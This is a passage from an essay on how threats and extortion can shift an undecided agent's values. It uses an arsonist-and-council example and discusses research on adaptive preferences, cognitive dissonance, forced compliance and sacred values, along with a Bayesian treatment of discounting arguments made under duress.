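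A ransom demand, however, is not obviously arbitrary. The council may take it for the estimate of someone who has studied the forest, when it reflects what the arsonist thinks the council will pay. If this mistake led the council to raise the value it assigns the forest under theory B from 1,000 to 1,500, the most it would pay would rise from 106 to 156.

An agent whose values have not yet formed may be even more exposed to pressure. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec report three studies in which some people couldn't say whether an experience was good or bad, even after trying a sample of it. Someone in that state could adopt from the other side both the idea that the thing has value and a figure for how much.

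### Coming to want what the threatener allows

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster describes adaptive preferences, which people form by ceasing to want what they can't have. The title comes from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to be content, because the fox neither plans nor notices the change. Suppose an arsonist threatens to burn the forest if the council hires a warden. After a few years without one, the council may decide that wardens were never worth the money, and the arsonist no longer needs to threaten it.

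Aronson and Carlsmith's experiment tested whether threats have this effect on children. Twenty-two children, most of them four years old, ranked five toys by choosing between them in pairs. The experimenter then left each child alone for ten minutes and allowed the child to play with every toy except the one ranked second. Each child did this twice, about 45 days apart. In one session, the experimenter said he would be annoyed if the child played with the forbidden toy. In the other, he said he would be very angry, take all his toys home and never come back. No child played with the forbidden toy in either session. Later, half of the children took part in a third session, in which he instead took the toy away with him.

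| Child's ranking of the toy afterwards | Mild threat | Severe threat | Toy removed, no threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 4 | 14 | 7 |
| Unchanged | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Lower | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Aronson and Carlsmith explain this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding two thoughts that don't fit together. A child who obeys a mild threat has less reason to leave an attractive toy alone than one who obeys a severe threat, and can make up for this by deciding that the toy isn't so attractive. The severe threat probably didn't make the toy more appealing, because the toy's ranking rose just as often when the experimenter took it away instead.

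If this explanation is right, a threatener who wants to change his target's values should use the smallest threat that works. An arsonist who threatens to burn the whole forest might get his way without changing anyone's opinion of wardens, while a neighbour who hints at trouble might change it permanently. But the evidence that the change lasts is weak. Of the 11 children who heard the mild threat first, five ranked the toy lower 45 days later and one ranked it higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

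These children also weren't undecided, since they could already rank the toys consistently. Older children may react in the opposite way. The textbook page *psychological reactance* describes a 1974 experiment by Allen and Allen in which an adult told children, without explanation, not to play with one toy. Preschoolers then ranked that toy lower, but fourth graders ranked it higher.

Adaptation can also weaken a threat. A council that expects to lose its forest may stop caring about it, and in Frankfurt's view, someone who doesn't care about a thing loses nothing when it is harmed. For now, the council should refuse to plough up a meadow worth 200 to save a forest worth 106. If years of pressure lead it to value meadows half as much, the meadow is worth only 100 and the council gives in. If it comes to value forests half as much instead, the forest is worth only 53 and the arsonist has to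 demand something smaller. The council is then harder to coerce, but only because it cares less about something it may have been right to value.

### Reasoning towards giving in

People who have given in, or expect to, may look for arguments that they were right. Which view attracts them depends on the demand. If the arsonist wants money, paying looks wiser the more the forest is worth, so the council has a motive to believe theory B. Each percentage point of credence it shifts from theory C to theory B raises the most it would pay by 10. If he instead wants the council to give up its warden, the council has a motive to believe theory C.

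In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) ask what happens to someone's private opinion when others force him to contradict it. They cite two earlier studies, by Janis and King, in which people's opinions moved towards what they had been made to say. According to dissonance theory, opinions should move less when people have a good excuse, such as a large reward or a direct order. This would protect victims of extortion from this shift, because someone who pays under threat has an excellent excuse and doesn't need to persuade himself that paying was wise.

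A much larger experiment casts doubt on that protection. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,898 people through 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Most participants spent up to five minutes writing arguments for a policy that students tend to oppose, such as higher tuition fees at their own university. The experimenters reminded some that writing was voluntary and told others to begin. A third group wrote about a neutral topic.

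| Task | How free they felt to refuse (1–9) | Average change in support for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Argue for the policy, after a reminder that it was voluntary | 6.5 | +1.00 |
| Argue for the policy, on instruction | 4.4 | +0.97 |
| Write about something neutral | 6.9 | +0.47 |

On a nine-point scale, people who argued for the policy moved about half a point further towards it than people who didn't, and it made no difference whether they had felt free to refuse. So if an official drafts the case for paying the arsonist only because the mayor told him to, he may still come to believe some of it.

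The shift was small, from about 1.6 to about 2.6, so most participants still opposed the policy. A polite experimenter's instruction is also much milder than a threat, and a frightened person may react differently. But this experiment is better evidence about excuses than the one with 22 children, because it was far larger and Vaidis and colleagues had registered their main analyses in advance. It gives the council little reason to assume its judgment is safe just because everyone can see it is acting under duress.

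Like the children, these participants already had an opinion. The experiment shows that pressure to argue can shift a fairly settled view, but not that it shifts an unsettled one further. A larger shift seems likely, since an undecided person has fewer earlier conclusions to contradict, but a direct test would need to compare decided and undecided people under the same pressure.

### Values that people refuse to trade

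The nearest thing to that comparison comes from the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) surveyed 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. All of them opposed compromise on the issues studied, which included giving up land, sovereignty over Jerusalem and the refugees' right to return. Some also said that no benefit to their people, however great, could justify a trade, which Ginges and colleagues call treating the issue as a sacred value. This group included 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and roughly 80% of the refugees.

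Each participant considered one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. The basic version required a painful compromise. The second added a material benefit, such as $1,000 a year for every Palestinian family for ten years. In the third, the other side gave up or acknowledged something it held sacred, with no material gain for the participant. For example, Israel would formally renounce what it believed was its sacred right to the West Bank.

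The material benefit made participants without a sacred value less angry about the deal and less inclined to support violence against it, but it made those with a sacred value angrier and more supportive of violence. The symbolic concession made participants with a sacred value less angry and less supportive of violence. Among refugees, it roughly halved the odds of saying they would feel joy at a suicide attack.

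An absolute value can therefore protect its holder against inducements. But Ginges and colleagues added only benefits to these deals, not threats. They conclude that making the consequences of refusing worse may also backfire, and they quote a retired Israeli general who was struck that Hamas would rather endure an international boycott than recognise Israel. This example makes their conclusion plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

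An agent that declares a value absolute also shows threateners what to attack. If the council announces that its forest is beyond price, it will turn down any developer, but an arsonist can now demand its entire budget. An undecided council with a large budget would pay him at most 106. The announcement would protect the council from the arsonist only if it considered paying criminals equally unthinkable. Even then, as Ginges and colleagues note, people who won't trade a sacred value for money will sometimes trade it for another sacred value.

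Pressure can also turn an ordinary preference into an absolute one. The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012) quotes Atran on later work in which material incentives backfired for issues that originally had no religious meaning, including Iran's right to nuclear capability. If an undecided agent can come to treat something as sacred during a dispute, pressing it for a concession may make it more stubborn, so a threatener can't count on the agent's values moving his way.

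### Discounting what one concludes under pressure

An undecided agent could defend itself by noticing the pressure and giving less weight to any conclusion it reaches at the time. When a threat comes with a good argument, though, it is hard to say how much less weight the conclusion should get.

Suppose the arsonist's letter contains a new argument for theory B. If nobody were threatening the council, it would accept such an argument 80% of the time if theory B was true and 20% of the time if it was false. Accepting it should then raise the council's credence in theory B from 0.1 to about 0.31. But say there is a chance *s* that the threat would make the council accept any argument for paying, good or bad. Its acceptance is now less informative, because the odds on theory B should rise only by a factor of

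(*s* + 0.8(1 − *s*)) ÷ (*s* + 0.2(1 − *s*)).

The table assumes that the council keeps dividing the rest of its credence between theories A and C in the same proportion.

| Chance that the threat alone would persuade the council | Credence in theory B after accepting the argument | Most it should pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 312 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 251 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 149 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 106 |

If the council doesn't discount at all when *s* is 0.5, it will pay up to twice what it should. But it has to estimate *s* by examining its own reasoning, which the threat may have distorted. Neither experiment gives much reason for optimism. The students with high social security numbers knew where their figures came from, and the people who had written essays on instruction knew that the arguments weren't their own idea, but both groups were still influenced.

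A simpler rule, ignoring every argument that arrives with a threat, would let other people decide which arguments the council ignored. Suppose a developer has offered 200 for the forest and hears that a botanist is about to send the council a sound argument for theory B. With the argument, the council would value the forest at 312 and refuse to sell. If the developer arranges for an anonymous threat to arrive with the botanist's letter, demanding money to spare the trees, the council will ignore the argument, value the forest at 106 and accept his offer. Discounting the argument by the right amount doesn't fully solve this. If the threat really does give the council a 50% chance of accepting any argument for paying, the council should value the forest at 149, so it will still sell for 200.

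A conclusion that goes against the pressure doesn't need this discount. If the council reads the argument under threat and is still unconvinced, its credence in theory B should fall to about 0.03 whatever *s* is, because a threat that pushes only towards acceptance can't explain a rejection. This holds only if the council isn't being contrary, as the fourth graders were about the forbidden toy.

The best remedy is to separate the argument from the threat. The council could copy out the botanist's reasoning and send it to assessors who know nothing about the arsonist, so that *s* is zero for them. It could then follow their verdict without guessing how frightened it had been itself. This works for an argument that someone can write down, but not for a slow loss of interest in wardens that nobody argued for or noticed.

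A person deliberating alone has no uninformed assessors to consult. He can reconsider after the threat has passed, but the noise experiments suggest that a figure can still influence people's judgments after nine rounds of experience. A record of what he thought before the threat would be more useful, because it would at least show him how much his views had changed.
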